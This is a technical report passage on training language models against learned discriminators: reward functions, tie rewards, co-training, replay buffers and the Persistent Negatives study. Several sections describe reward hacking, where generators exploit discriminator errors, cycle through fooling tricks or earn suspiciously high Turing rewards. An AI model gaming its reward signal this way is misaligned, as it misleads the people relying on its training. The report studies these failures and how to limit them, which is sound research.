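The way to get a verdict with the least compute is a *scalar head*, a small extra layer that turns a language model's internal state into one number. Chi and colleagues add such a head to a copy of the generator and use the head's output at the end of the text as the score. The discriminator can also be much smaller than the generator. Gul and colleagues use one with 395 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the generator it trains.

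Making the discriminator larger than the generator didn't help in tests by Chi and colleagues. For a 3-billion-parameter generator, the average score an LLM judge gave the trained generator fell from 48.9 to 47.8 when the discriminator grew from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter generator, doubling the discriminator's size changed the score from 50.8 to 50.5. The researchers explain that the two models need to be evenly matched.

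A scalar head outputs a score without first generating any reasoning. Cai and colleagues instead use a discriminator that writes out its reasoning, then labels one of two answers as the expert's or declares a tie. This slowed training only moderately on their maths problems, where a step took 330 seconds, compared with 250 seconds when a verifier supplied the reward.

Experiments on the parts of this design used DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 maths problems with known answers. The known answers made it possible to measure how much the generator learned, even though its reward came only from the discriminator. With the full design, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters solved 41.3 percent of 635 test problems. The figure fell to 35.9 percent when the discriminator gave its verdict without reasoning, to 36.9 percent when it judged one answer at a time, and to 38.6 percent when it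 compared pairs but couldn't declare a tie.

Each of these figures has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of test problems, not counting differences between training runs. The 2.7-point loss from removing ties could easily be chance. The evidence for written reasoning is stronger, and the training records also show how each design failed.

### Why the discriminator collapsed to ties

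Without written reasoning, the discriminator ended up declaring a tie on every pair, and its rewards explain why. On DeepMath it received 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the generator's and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie had a higher expected reward whenever its chance of picking the expert's answer was below 55 percent. Deciding which of two answers to a hard problem is correct usually requires working through at least part of the problem. A discriminator that has to answer at once may rarely do better than a guess, in which case its best policy is to declare a tie every time.

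The generator then received its own tie reward, 0.6, for every draft. Equal rewards give no advantages, so it stopped learning. The discriminator was probably stuck too, since giving the same answer every time also makes its rewards equal. The generator still scored 35.9 percent, compared with 29.6 percent for the original model, perhaps because it had learned something before the collapse and the paper evaluates each run's best checkpoint.

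This kind of collapse can happen only when ties are allowed, so allowing them is safe only if the discriminator can usually score above the tie reward when there is a real difference. The exact size of the tie rewards mattered little. Accuracy on validation problems stayed between 40.7 and 42.0 percent as Cai and colleagues varied the discriminator's tie reward from 0.52 to 0.60, and between 40.2 and 42.0 percent as they varied the generator's from 0.2 to 0.6. For poetry, they set the discriminator's tie reward to 0.5, so a tie gives no more reward on average than a random guess.

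### One text at a time or two

When the discriminator judged single answers, the generator's rewards became much noisier. If the generator improves so much that the discriminator can only guess, each draft receives a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with a variance of 0.25, and training reinforces the drafts that happened to receive 1. A forced choice between two equally good answers has the same problem.

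Ties reduce the noise in the generator's reward. In the full design, the discriminator declared a tie in around 70 percent of its outputs after about 150 training steps. If the other 30 percent divide evenly between wins and losses, and a tie gives the generator a reward of 0.6, the variance is about 0.08, less than a third of the variance from guessing.

It isn't clear how far this result carries over to essays. Cai and colleagues report these ablations only for maths, where correct answers usually match, so an expert's answer next to the draft is almost an answer key. An economist's essay against free transport is much less useful for judging a draft that supports it. The discriminator would have to weigh two different arguments, and it might learn to declare a tie just because they are hard to compare.

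Reading two texts together also has practical drawbacks. The discriminator needs a second text whenever it grades something, and it may come to prefer whichever text comes first, as the LLM judge did in the test by Jia and colleagues. Shuffling the order during training should reduce that bias.

A discriminator needs less compute if it reads one text at a time and texts are compared only in the training loss. Chi and colleagues do this with the Bradley–Terry loss. On their main test set, a 3-billion-parameter generator scored 48.9 with this loss and 47.9 with cross-entropy, while GPT-5, the model it was imitating, scored 51.7. On three other test sets, the generator averaged 47.9 with Bradley–Terry and 46.4 with cross-entropy. Fine-tuning alone scored 47.5 on the main set and averaged 46.2 on the others, so the cross-entropy version gained very little from its discriminator.

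The paper credits the pairwise loss with more stable discriminator training. This may be because the pairwise loss leaves the constant c in the ideal pairwise score free, and GRPO subtracts c anyway. Cross-entropy fixes c, so the discriminator must learn how recognisable the generator's work is on each prompt as well as which responses look more expert. The evidence is a small experiment with one generator, but the change adds almost no overhead.

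*UniCreative* (2026), which trains a grader for creative writing, argues for comparing texts instead of scoring each one separately, because a mark of 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed reference and comparing texts on the same prompt removes differences in prompt difficulty. It also argues that comparisons should reduce the bias towards long texts.

The results of Gul and colleagues support this only in part. They tried replacing their discriminator with a prompted LLM judge. When the judge rated each conversation from 1 to 5, 14.0 percent of the trained model's conversations passed as real with at least one of three detectors. When the judge chose between a simulated conversation and a real one, 24.5 percent passed. With their own discriminator, which read one conversation at a time, 71.8 percent passed. Two of the detectors were built the same way as this discriminator, which may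 have favoured it, but Pangram, an independent AI-text detector, ranked the three methods in the same order. Comparing conversations helped the judge, but using a trained discriminator instead helped much more. The discriminator's advantage depended on retraining it during the run, since a frozen one did worse than either judge.

### How readable the reasons are

Written reasons should make a verdict easier to check, and on maths they do, because anyone who knows the subject can follow the steps. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the task is to make 24 from 20, 45, 10 and 23. The discriminator calculates that one answer equals 24 and the other 87, and picks the first. In another, it solves an integral itself and picks the answer that matches its result.

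The poetry example is much less clear. The discriminator compares two poems about sudden death. It first credits Poem 2 with imagery "relating directly to the well-known disaster", meaning the Titanic, but later writes that the poem "doesn't explicitly use tragedy". It chooses Poem 2 after praising its "more static and inventive feeling".

Nothing in the training discourages this, because the discriminator's reward depends only on its final label. A muddled argument that ends by picking the expert's poem gets the same reward as a good one. Sound reasoning is usually the best way to reach the right label on a maths problem, but with poems the discriminator might recognise the generator by a habit of phrasing and pad its answer with conventional criticism before giving a verdict. The prompt may encourage this by telling the model to act as an expert poetry critic, even though the training reward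 depends on identifying which poem the expert wrote.

Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a compact, stable rubric even from the discriminator's detailed justifications. They suggest that its preferences may combine many factors. Those preferences also shift as the generator changes. For example, fabricated evidence no longer helps the discriminator tell the generator's work from the experts' once the generator fabricates as rarely as they do. The reasons collected over a whole training run would therefore be a history of the generator's faults, with no fixed weight on any of them.

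The discriminator in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* writes a brief analysis, then the score, then a rationale, all within 128 tokens during training. The rationale is mainly for explanation and can't have influenced the score, because it is written afterward.

The calculation behind Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator can be inspected, although the discriminator gives no written reasons. It multiplies the eight features, their squares and their 28 pairwise products by fixed coefficients and adds up the results. For responses to adults, the coefficients on length (in units of 2,048 tokens) and on its square were 2.57 and 2.75. If the pairwise products are ignored, extending a response from 500 to 1,000 tokens roughly triples the odds that the discriminator labels it "expert". The researchers used these coefficients to trace a failed training run to response length. The features are less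 transparent, since the helpfulness score comes from another language model.

Written reasons, unlike these coefficients, can cover any fault in the text, and a person can check many of them. If one of the reasons is that an essay's traffic figures are invented, an economist can look up the figures. A correct criticism is useful even if the verdict depended on something else.

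## Turning the verdict into a reward

A trainer can use a discriminator's score directly as the reward, or first apply a function that stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Any increasing function keeps the outputs in the same order, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. The choice of function can therefore affect how the generator learns, even with the same discriminator.

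### Four functions of the same score

Damani and colleagues compare four functions of D, the probability that an expert wrote the text. The first is D itself. The second is the *logit*, log(D/(1 − D)), which for an ideal discriminator is the logarithm of the density ratio. The third is log(1/(1 − D)), which Ho and Ermon used in their original imitation-learning method, and the fourth is the square root of D/(1 − D).

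| Reward | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | D = 0.99 | Range | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)), the logit | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | Unbounded in both directions | Reverse KL |
| log(1/(1 − D)) | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | From 0, no upper limit | One-sided Jensen–Shannon |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 1 | 3 | 9.95 | From 0, no upper limit | Squared Hellinger |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 to 1 | Vincze–Le Cam |

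A *divergence* measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. With an ideal discriminator, the average reward over the generator's own texts equals a constant minus a multiple of the divergence in the table, so a higher average means a generator closer to the experts. For D, the average is

½ − ¼ × sum over all texts of (expert(y) − generator(y))² / (expert(y) + generator(y))

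and the sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. In the three-essay example it is 0.65 for the original generator, so D averages 0.34, compared with 0.50 for a generator that matches the experts. The average logit is minus the KL divergence from the generator to the experts, here −0.96. The one-sided Jensen–Shannon divergence is the KL divergence from the generator to an even mixture of the two sources. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus the sum of √(expert(y) × generator(y)).

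These results describe the average reward when the discriminator is ideal for each generator. A single update holds the discriminator fixed, so it follows the gradient of the divergence exactly only when the reward is the logit or the square root. When the reward is D, an exact step would use D² instead, which favours the most expert-like texts somewhat more strongly.

Which fault is penalized most depends on the divergence. Suppose half of the economists argue for free transport and half against. One generator writes flawless essays but always argues against. A second covers both sides as the economists do, except that 5 percent of its essays are gibberish no economist would write. An ideal discriminator gives gibberish a D of 0, so the logit averages minus infinity for the second generator, compared with −0.69 for the first. The average of D ranks them the other way round, at 0.33 for the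 first and 0.49 for the second.

This is why reverse KL has a reputation for narrowing a model's output. It penalises a model much less for leaving out half of what experts write than for writing something they never would. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that forward KL, which averages over the target distribution's texts, would favour covering everything, but requires samples from that distribution. Such samples are unavailable in many reinforcement-learning problems. Here the expert essays provide them, and supervised fine-tuning on those essays already minimises forward KL, with the drawbacks described earlier.

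### Four essays in one update

Suppose the generator writes four essays on one prompt, and the discriminator gives them D = 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With D as the reward, the mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. The average squared difference is 0.08, so the standard deviation is 0.283. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives group-relative advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first essay more likely and the last one less likely. The rewards for the other two contribute nothing to the update.

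| Reward | Rewards of the four essays | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Logit | 2.20, 0, 0, −2.20 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| log(1/(1 − D)) | 2.30, 0.69, 0.69, 0.11 | +1.66, −0.31, −0.31, −1.03 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 3, 1, 1, 0.33 | +1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |

The last two functions stretch the top of the scale, so they reinforce the best essay more strongly and mildly penalize the two middling ones. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains that every word of a response shares the same advantage. If the first essay has an excellent argument and one invented statistic, the update reinforces both.

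Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't affect training. If the four logits each rise by 3, to 5.20, 3, 3 and 0.80, the mean also rises by 3, so each logit's difference from the mean stays the same. This still holds with a KL penalty, because the constant multiplies every essay's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

But the constant cancels only if it is added to the reward itself. If the trainer converts the raised logits back to probabilities and uses those as rewards, they become 0.99, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.69, and the advantages become +0.80, +0.46, +0.46 and −1.71. The update now mostly discourages the worst essay. A discriminator trained on pairs has scores that are only defined up to a constant for each prompt. Its raw score is therefore safe to use as a reward, but mapping that score to the range from 0 to 1 makes the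 update depend on the arbitrary constant.

Some trainers, including those used by Damani and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, don't divide by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues found that the division introduced bias. Without it, the first essay's advantage is 0.4 with D but 2.20 with the logit, so the choice of function also changes the size of the update and how much weight one prompt gets relative to another.

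### One overrated essay

Now suppose the four scores are 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, but the discriminator has overrated the first essay, which is full of impressive-looking citations, and the second is really the best. With D as the reward, the differences from the mean are +0.27, +0.18, −0.22 and −0.22. The overrated essay gets the largest push, but the best one still gets about two-thirds as much.

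With the square root, the rewards are 9.95, 3, 1 and 1, and the differences are +6.21, −0.74, −2.74 and −2.74. The one mistake raises the mean so much that the update discourages the best essay. The logit is less extreme, giving +2.90 and +0.50 to the top two, but the overrated essay still receives 85 percent of the total positive difference. If the discriminator's score for that essay rises to 0.9999, the square root rises to 100, while D rises by less than 0.01.

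Dividing by the standard deviation limits the damage to other prompts, since no essay in a group of four can then have an advantage above 1.73. But it can't make the best essay's advantage positive again, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

Damani and colleagues chose D partly because bounded rewards give less noisy updates. They also wanted an average reward that is never negative, because they multiply the reward by a correctness check and a negative reward would score a correct answer below a wrong one. These reasons are theoretical, since the researchers used D in all their experiments and did not compare it with the other three.

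Orsini and colleagues compared reward functions on simulated robots. In their first large experiment, an exponential reward, whose magnitude is about 455 at D = 0.99, did much worse than the others, and clipping its extreme values helped considerably. Clipping did little for the logit or log(1/(1 − D)), so an unbounded reward isn't always harmful. The logit worked best with machine-made demonstrations, and log(1/(1 − D)) worked best with human ones.

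They also found that the sign of a reward can matter. A robot collects a reward at every step, so an always-positive reward encourages it to keep going, and an always-negative one encourages it to stop early. Giving an essay a single reward at the end avoids this problem, but adding up a discriminator's scores for each paragraph could reintroduce it by rewarding the generator for extra paragraphs.

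D has a weakness at the other end of the scale, where the discriminator easily recognises every draft as model-written. Two such drafts might score 0.001 and 0.01. Under an ideal discriminator, the second has a density ratio about ten times as high, but their rewards differ by only 0.009, while their logits differ by 2.3. Unless the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, a generator trained on D would learn very little from such a group.

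### What a tie is worth

When a discriminator compares two answers and gives only a label, the trainer has to choose a reward for each label. In Cai and colleagues' game, each model receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For a tie, the generator receives 0.6 and the discriminator receives 0.5 or 0.55.

The discriminator's reward for a tie has to be at least 0.5. If it were lower, guessing would earn more on average even when the discriminator detects no difference, and those guesses would put back the noise that ties remove from the generator's reward.

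The generator needs a tie reward for a different reason. Suppose the discriminator declares a tie on two of four drafts and picks the expert's answer over the other two. With a tie reward of 0.6, the drafts receive 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, and the update favours the two that equalled the expert. If ties received 0, all four drafts would receive 0 and the generator would learn nothing from the two ties. It could earn a reward only when the discriminator mistook its draft for the expert's, which would encourage it to look for the discriminator's errors. Some of that incentive remains even at 0.6, because a win receives 0.4 more than a tie.

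The exact size of the generator's reward for a tie mattered little on maths, perhaps because any positive value separates a tie from a loss.

### More human than the human

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, limit the reward for winning more directly. They trained a language model to write what a particular person would say next in a chat or a Reddit discussion. A judge sees the person's earlier messages, the current conversation, the real reply and a generated one, and rates from 1 to 7 which reply the person wrote. A 1 means definitely the real one, a 4 means that the judge can't tell, and a 7 means definitely the generated one. The "Turing reward" is

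(min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6

so ratings of 1 to 5 earn 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67, and ratings of 6 and 7 earn no more than a 5. If the aim is to sound like the person, a reply that seems much more like them than their own words is suspect. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of reward hacking in early runs.

Suppose four replies are rated 7, 4, 4 and 3. Without the cap, their advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00, so replies that the judge can't distinguish from the real one are penalized. With the cap, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The suspicious reply, rated 7, still gets the highest advantage, because the cap removes the incentive to go from 5 to 7 but doesn't make a 7 worse than a 5. A formula that peaked at 4 would do that, but it might punish replies that the judge had overrated by chance.

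Wang and colleagues use Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large general-purpose model, as the judge, and they don't train it to tell real replies from generated ones. They give it a long prompt with instructions to score each reply's target, goal and style, subtract penalties for faults such as chatbot-like formatting, and convert the difference between the two totals into the rating. In this report's terms it is an LLM judge, although it performs a discriminator's task. A separate penalty takes up to 0.4 off the reward for chat replies that fall outside 60 to 140 percent of the real reply's length.

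Capping high scores makes more sense for a prompted judge than for a discriminator. If an ideal discriminator gives an essay a D of 0.99, experts are 99 times as likely as the generator to write that essay, and retraining lowers the score as the generator learns to write such essays more often. A prompted judge's 7 has no such meaning, and it doesn't fall as the generator repeats whatever earned it.

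### Variety against a fixed discriminator

If training never changes the discriminator, each text's score is fixed, and the average reward can't exceed the highest score. The generator does best by writing the top-scoring text every time. In the three-essay example, that is the careful essay, whichever of the four functions the trainer uses. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes models that narrow their output further than the rewards justify, settling on a few dominant responses even though many alternatives have comparable rewards.

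With the KL penalty, the target is instead the starting model reweighted by exp(reward/β). This is the formula given earlier, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also derives. In the three-essay example, a logit reward with β = 1 reproduces the experts' proportions. With β = 0.1, the density ratios are raised to the tenth power, and the generator writes something other than the careful essay less than one time in a million.

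Cai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues set β to 0.001, as do Damani and colleagues in their story experiments. With D as the reward, a difference of 0.01 between two essays' scores multiplies their relative probability in the target distribution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training usually stops long before the generator reaches that distribution, but a penalty this weak can't be what keeps its essays varied.

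*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, the best generator gives nonzero probability to every output the starting model could produce, and concludes that the generator can't collapse to a single output. But the proof sets no useful minimum for these probabilities, so an output with a one-in-a-million chance would still satisfy it.

The penalty preserves the variety of the starting model's essays, which may differ from that of the experts' essays. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the reward reweights the starting model's probabilities, so two essays with equal rewards keep their original ratio. If the starting model argues for free transport nine times as often as against it, and the discriminator scores both positions equally, the ratio stays at nine to one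 regardless of how the economists are split. In a theoretical analysis, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity when the starting model is already capable, but can hold back valid answers to which that model gave a low probability.

Damani and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty could replace the discriminator in story writing. They trained generators on the LLM judge's verdict alone, with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The strongest penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but reduced the gains in reward. The generator trained with a discriminator stayed even closer to human stories with β at 0.001. The researchers suggest that the penalty works word by word, while qualities such as tone and structure depend on the whole text.

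Co-training, which updates the discriminator as the generator changes, removes the fixed top score. If the generator writes only the careful essay, the ideal discriminator lowers that essay's score from 0.78 to 0.41 and raises the other two to 1. The generator would then get more reward for writing those two again, including the one with fabricated evidence, until its essays matched the experts' proportions. But it receives rewards only for essays it writes. If it has stopped producing an argument altogether, scoring can't bring it back, so even a co-trained discriminator depends on the generator keeping some of its original variety.

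## Training the discriminator and the generator together

Co-training alternates between updating the generator so that its essays score higher and updating the discriminator so that it recognises the essays the generator now writes. Each update changes the problem the other model is learning to solve, so the process can become unstable in ways that training against a fixed reward does not.

### One training step

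The loop below shows a common form of co-training, with small illustrative numbers.

```
start with an empty store of past pairs
for each training step:
    draw 32 prompts, each with its expert essay
    sample 8 essays per prompt from the generator
    score the 256 sampled essays with the discriminator
    convert the 8 scores on each prompt into advantages
    update the generator with these advantages
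    pair each sampled essay with the expert essay on its prompt
    draw 128 of these new pairs and 128 pairs from the store
        (use only new pairs while the store is empty)
    update the discriminator on the 256 pairs
    add the new pairs to the store and delete the oldest
```

The generator learns only from its new essays, because GRPO uses the current generator's own essays to estimate how to improve it. The discriminator can also learn from old essays, which are still valid examples of machine writing. Each old essay is stored with its prompt and expert essay, so the discriminator always compares two answers to the same prompt.

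The order of the updates varies. Chi and colleagues update the generator first, as in the loop above. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* updates the discriminator first, then uses the new version to score the drafts. Cai and colleagues use one model as both generator and discriminator and train both roles in a single update.

### Keeping the two models evenly matched

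A discriminator that rejects every draft can leave the generator with nothing to learn from. Suppose the discriminator gives only a label, each draft has a 1 percent chance of passing as the expert's, and the generator writes 16 drafts per prompt. On 85 percent of prompts, the discriminator rejects all 16, so the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. A numerical score still ranks the rejected drafts, but if they are all very unlike expert work, small differences in score may have little to do with quality.

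A discriminator that can't tell the two sources apart does produce differences in reward, but they are mostly noise.

One remedy is to prepare both models before the game begins. Chi and colleagues start with a *warm-up*, one pass over the training data in which the generator fine-tunes on GPT-5's responses while the discriminator learns to tell those responses from the generator's. For the first ten steps of the warm-up, only the discriminator trains. They tested each half of this preparation on a generator with 7 billion parameters, using scores from an LLM judge:

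| Training | Main test set | Average of three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial training, both models warmed up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Without the generator's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

The discriminator's warm-up mattered more than the generator's. Without it, the generator ended up slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone. The paper's explanation is that an unprepared discriminator can't give informative feedback to a generator that has already improved. Without the generator's warm-up, the discriminator could easily recognise the early drafts. But that warm-up also gives the generator a pass of direct imitation training, so a better balance between the two models may not explain the whole difference.

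Fine-tuning the generator first is less suitable when the generator reasons before answering, because expert examples without reasoning could teach it to answer immediately. Damani and colleagues skipped this step in their bug-fixing experiments, but they trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps.

They also slow the discriminator down later by training it only when its accuracy on the latest drafts is below 0.8. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use a similar rule for generators that write scientific abstracts and solve problems with known answers. They skip the discriminator's update when a moving average of its accuracy exceeds 0.90 for multiplication or 0.75 for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, depending on the task, they update it anyway.

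Suppose the discriminator reaches 80 percent accuracy on the transport essays just by detecting subheadings. Under such a rule, its training pauses, and the generator gets a higher reward for drafts with fewer subheadings. As such drafts become common, accuracy falls, training resumes, and the discriminator has to learn another difference, perhaps in how the essays use evidence. Bou and colleagues describe adversarial training as this kind of curriculum, moving from superficial features to deeper ones.

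The rule could also skip discriminator updates indefinitely. If every draft has subheadings, no draft earns more for leaving them out, and the generator may never drop them. The discriminator's accuracy would stay high, and it would never learn to assess evidence. A cap on skipped updates protects against this. It also limits how long the generator has to learn to exploit an unchanging discriminator.

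These rules may affect how large the discriminator should be. Chi and colleagues found no benefit from a discriminator larger than the generator, and attributed this to the need to keep the two balanced. Bou and colleagues kept the generator fixed on three tasks with known answers, and larger discriminators generally gave it more useful rewards. Their pauses may have kept the larger discriminators from getting too far ahead of the generator. But the two papers also used different tasks and losses, so the cause of the difference isn't clear.

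### Forgetting and cycling

Even when the generator and discriminator are evenly matched, training can cycle through the same flaws. Suppose the generator pads its essays with long lists of cities that abolished fares. The discriminator learns to penalize the lists, so the generator switches to invented quotations from transport officials. The new drafts contain no lists, so the discriminator's training data no longer reinforces that penalty. Learning to recognize the quotations may then overwrite what the discriminator learned about lists. Lists then score well again, and the generator can return to them.

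Two 2018 papers describe this problem in image generation. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* points out that a discriminator trained only on current samples faces a sequence of different tasks, one for each version of the generator. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. According to *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, a generator with a narrow range of outputs can therefore keep moving from one kind of output to another without ever learning the full distribution. That paper reports better images and image captions when the discriminator's training counteracts forgetting.

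A discriminator can also forget what it has learned when the generator succeeds. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) notes that a discriminator doesn't need to retain any useful knowledge when the generator is perfect. If the generator later gets worse, the discriminator may have to relearn how to detect the same faults.

The usual remedy is a *replay buffer*, a store of earlier drafts that stay in the discriminator's training data. Cai and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter generator solved 41.3 percent of the DeepMath test problems with the buffer and 35.4 percent without it, the largest drop from removing any of the five features they tested. After about 300 steps without the buffer, the discriminator's reward began to swing widely. The generator seemed to cycle through patterns that fooled the discriminator for a while. Eventually the discriminator labeled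 every pair a tie, and learning stopped.

Methods differ in how much old work they use and how far back it goes:

| Method | Old drafts in the discriminator's training | How far back they go |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Half | The whole run |
| Damani and colleagues | Half from a store of recent drafts, half from a random sample of all drafts so far | The whole run |
| *Persistent Negatives* | Half | 16 steps |
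| Bou and colleagues, on grant abstracts | One third | 500 steps |

Damani and colleagues keep drafts in two stores. The first always holds the newest drafts, so the discriminator keeps up with the generator. The second is a *reservoir*, in which every draft so far has roughly the same chance of being stored, so a trick from step 50 can still appear in training at step 1,000.

Old drafts also change what the discriminator learns, because they change the denominator of the density ratio. Suppose the generator in the three-essay example now matches the experts, but half of the generated essays in the discriminator's training data come from the original generator. The generated essays are then careful, mixed or fabricated with probabilities 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, and the ideal scores are 0.61, 0.48 and 0.15 instead of 0.5 for all three. The discriminator still penalizes fabricated evidence,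 which pushes the generator to fabricate less often than the experts do.

In this case the bias is welcome, but it also applies to harmless habits. A generator that once used too many subheadings might learn to use fewer than the experts do. If the store covers only 16 steps, the bias disappears soon after the generator stops changing, but if it covers the whole run, the bias fades only as newer drafts come to outnumber the old ones.

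### Persistent negatives

*Persistent Negatives*, published by a team at Meta AI in September 2026, examines stored drafts in more detail by comparing the method of Chi and colleagues with a version that draws half of the discriminator's 256 pairs from a store of 4,096 recent pairs. Each stored pair replaces a new one, so the discriminator does the same amount of training in both versions.

The paper argues that the reward shouldn't depend too heavily on one version of the generator. In its example, every answer is either A or B. The expert model writes A 80 percent of the time, and the current generator 20 percent. If the discriminator trains only on new drafts, the ideal scores are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for A and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for B, a gap of 2.77.

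Suppose the store contains equal numbers of A and B. A mixture of half new and half stored drafts contains A with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, and B with probability 0.65. The scores become log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83 for A and log(0.2/0.65) = −1.18 for B. The discriminator still scores A higher, but the gap shrinks to 2.01 because recent versions of the generator wrote A more often than the current one does.

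Stored drafts can also widen the reward gap. If the example is reversed, the current generator writes A and B equally often and the stored drafts are 20 percent A. New drafts alone would give a gap of 1.39, but the mixture is the same as before, so the gap is again 2.01. If the generator alternates between these two states, the gap from new drafts alone alternates between 2.77 and 1.39, while the gap from the mixture stays at 2.01.

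With only two kinds of answer, this steadiness wouldn't affect the generator's update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so any positive gap between their scores produces the same advantages. With more kinds of answer, stored drafts do affect the update, because they change some gaps more than others.

Training on stored pairs from earlier rounds makes the discriminator's loss rise if it forgets how to recognise old faults. Suppose the generator stops hallucinating facts and starts refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on new drafts can then forget how to recognise hallucinations without any increase in its loss. If half of its training pairs are stored ones and it can only guess on them, its average loss on those pairs is about 0.69. Its average loss over all pairs is then at least half of that, about 0.35, however well it recognises refusals.

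The paper also derives a condition under which stored drafts make the reward more accurate. It takes the ideal score for the current generator as the target and splits the average squared error of a learned score into two parts. *Variance* measures how much the score changes from one training run to another, and *bias* measures how far the average score is from the target. Stored drafts introduce bias because they come from older generators, but they may reduce variance. They reduce the total error if

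squared bias < reduction in variance

In the original two-answer example, the gap is off by 0.77. The squared bias is about 0.09, which is 0.77² multiplied by the current generator's probabilities for the two answers, 0.2 and 0.8. Stored drafts therefore help if they reduce the variance by more than 0.09. Recent drafts are safer than very old ones because a large change in the generator makes the bias larger.

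The condition rests on the strong assumptions that a discriminator trained only on new drafts would be correct on average and that stored drafts reduce the variance. The experiments don't measure the bias or the variance, so the case for the method depends on whether the generators improve.

The researchers trained two generators, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on GPT-5 responses and tested them on four sets of prompts. Three LLM judges each marked the generator's answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10. The score is the generator's share of the total marks, so 50 percent means the two answers received equal marks.

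| Generator and judge | Fine-tuning only | New drafts only | Half stored drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

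The average gains from stored drafts range from 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. If the reference answer and the generator's answer both start at 7 out of 10, a gain of one percentage point corresponds to about 0.3 of a mark. But for the Qwen generator, two of the three judges scored adversarial training little higher than fine-tuning until the researchers added stored drafts.

Stored drafts did better in all 24 combinations of generator, judge and prompt set. The researchers warn against counting these as 24 independent tests, since they share prompts and answers. They also trained each generator three times with each method, which is better than a single comparison but too few runs to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

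The discriminator's accuracy was also steadier with stored drafts. In one run of 748 updates, accuracy on new drafts fell below 50 percent six times without stored drafts and once with them. The lowest value was 41.4 percent without them and 46.1 percent with them. But each discriminator was paired with a different generator, so a steadier generator might explain the difference.

The researchers had the final discriminators from both methods score the same eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.80, so the two discriminators agreed on most of the ordering but would have trained a generator somewhat differently. The paper doesn't claim that this difference caused the better results.

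The store covers only 16 steps, while the swings that Cai and colleagues saw without a buffer began after about 300 steps. A store this short can smooth out sudden changes, but it can't keep examples of a trick that the generator stopped using 100 steps ago. The two experiments therefore support different uses of old drafts, and a method could combine these uses, as Damani and colleagues do with their two stores.

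### Sharing one model, and the cost

Training two language models takes more memory than training one. Cai and colleagues avoid this by training a single model both to answer questions and to compare two answers, using the prompt to specify the task. Each batch contains examples of both tasks, and one update adjusts the shared weights for both.

The generator and the discriminator can share one model because their skills overlap. A model that learns to find the mistake in someone else's solution may also learn to avoid making it. Accuracy on DeepMath was 41.3 percent with a shared model and 39.4 percent with separate models. That difference is about the size of the standard error of either figure, so the test found no obvious harm from sharing but doesn't establish that it helped.

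Sharing gives the trainer another way to control the balance, by choosing how much each job counts in the update. On DeepMath, the discriminator's part had eight times the weight of the generator's. On poetry, Cai and colleagues got validation scores of 66.2 when the generator had one third of the weight, 68.8 when it had two thirds and 64.0 when it had four fifths.

The drawback is that the discriminator has to be the same size as the generator. Bou and colleagues use separate models, and for grant abstracts they train a 32-billion-parameter generator against a 235-billion-parameter discriminator. This increases the cost of training, but the finished generator runs without the discriminator.

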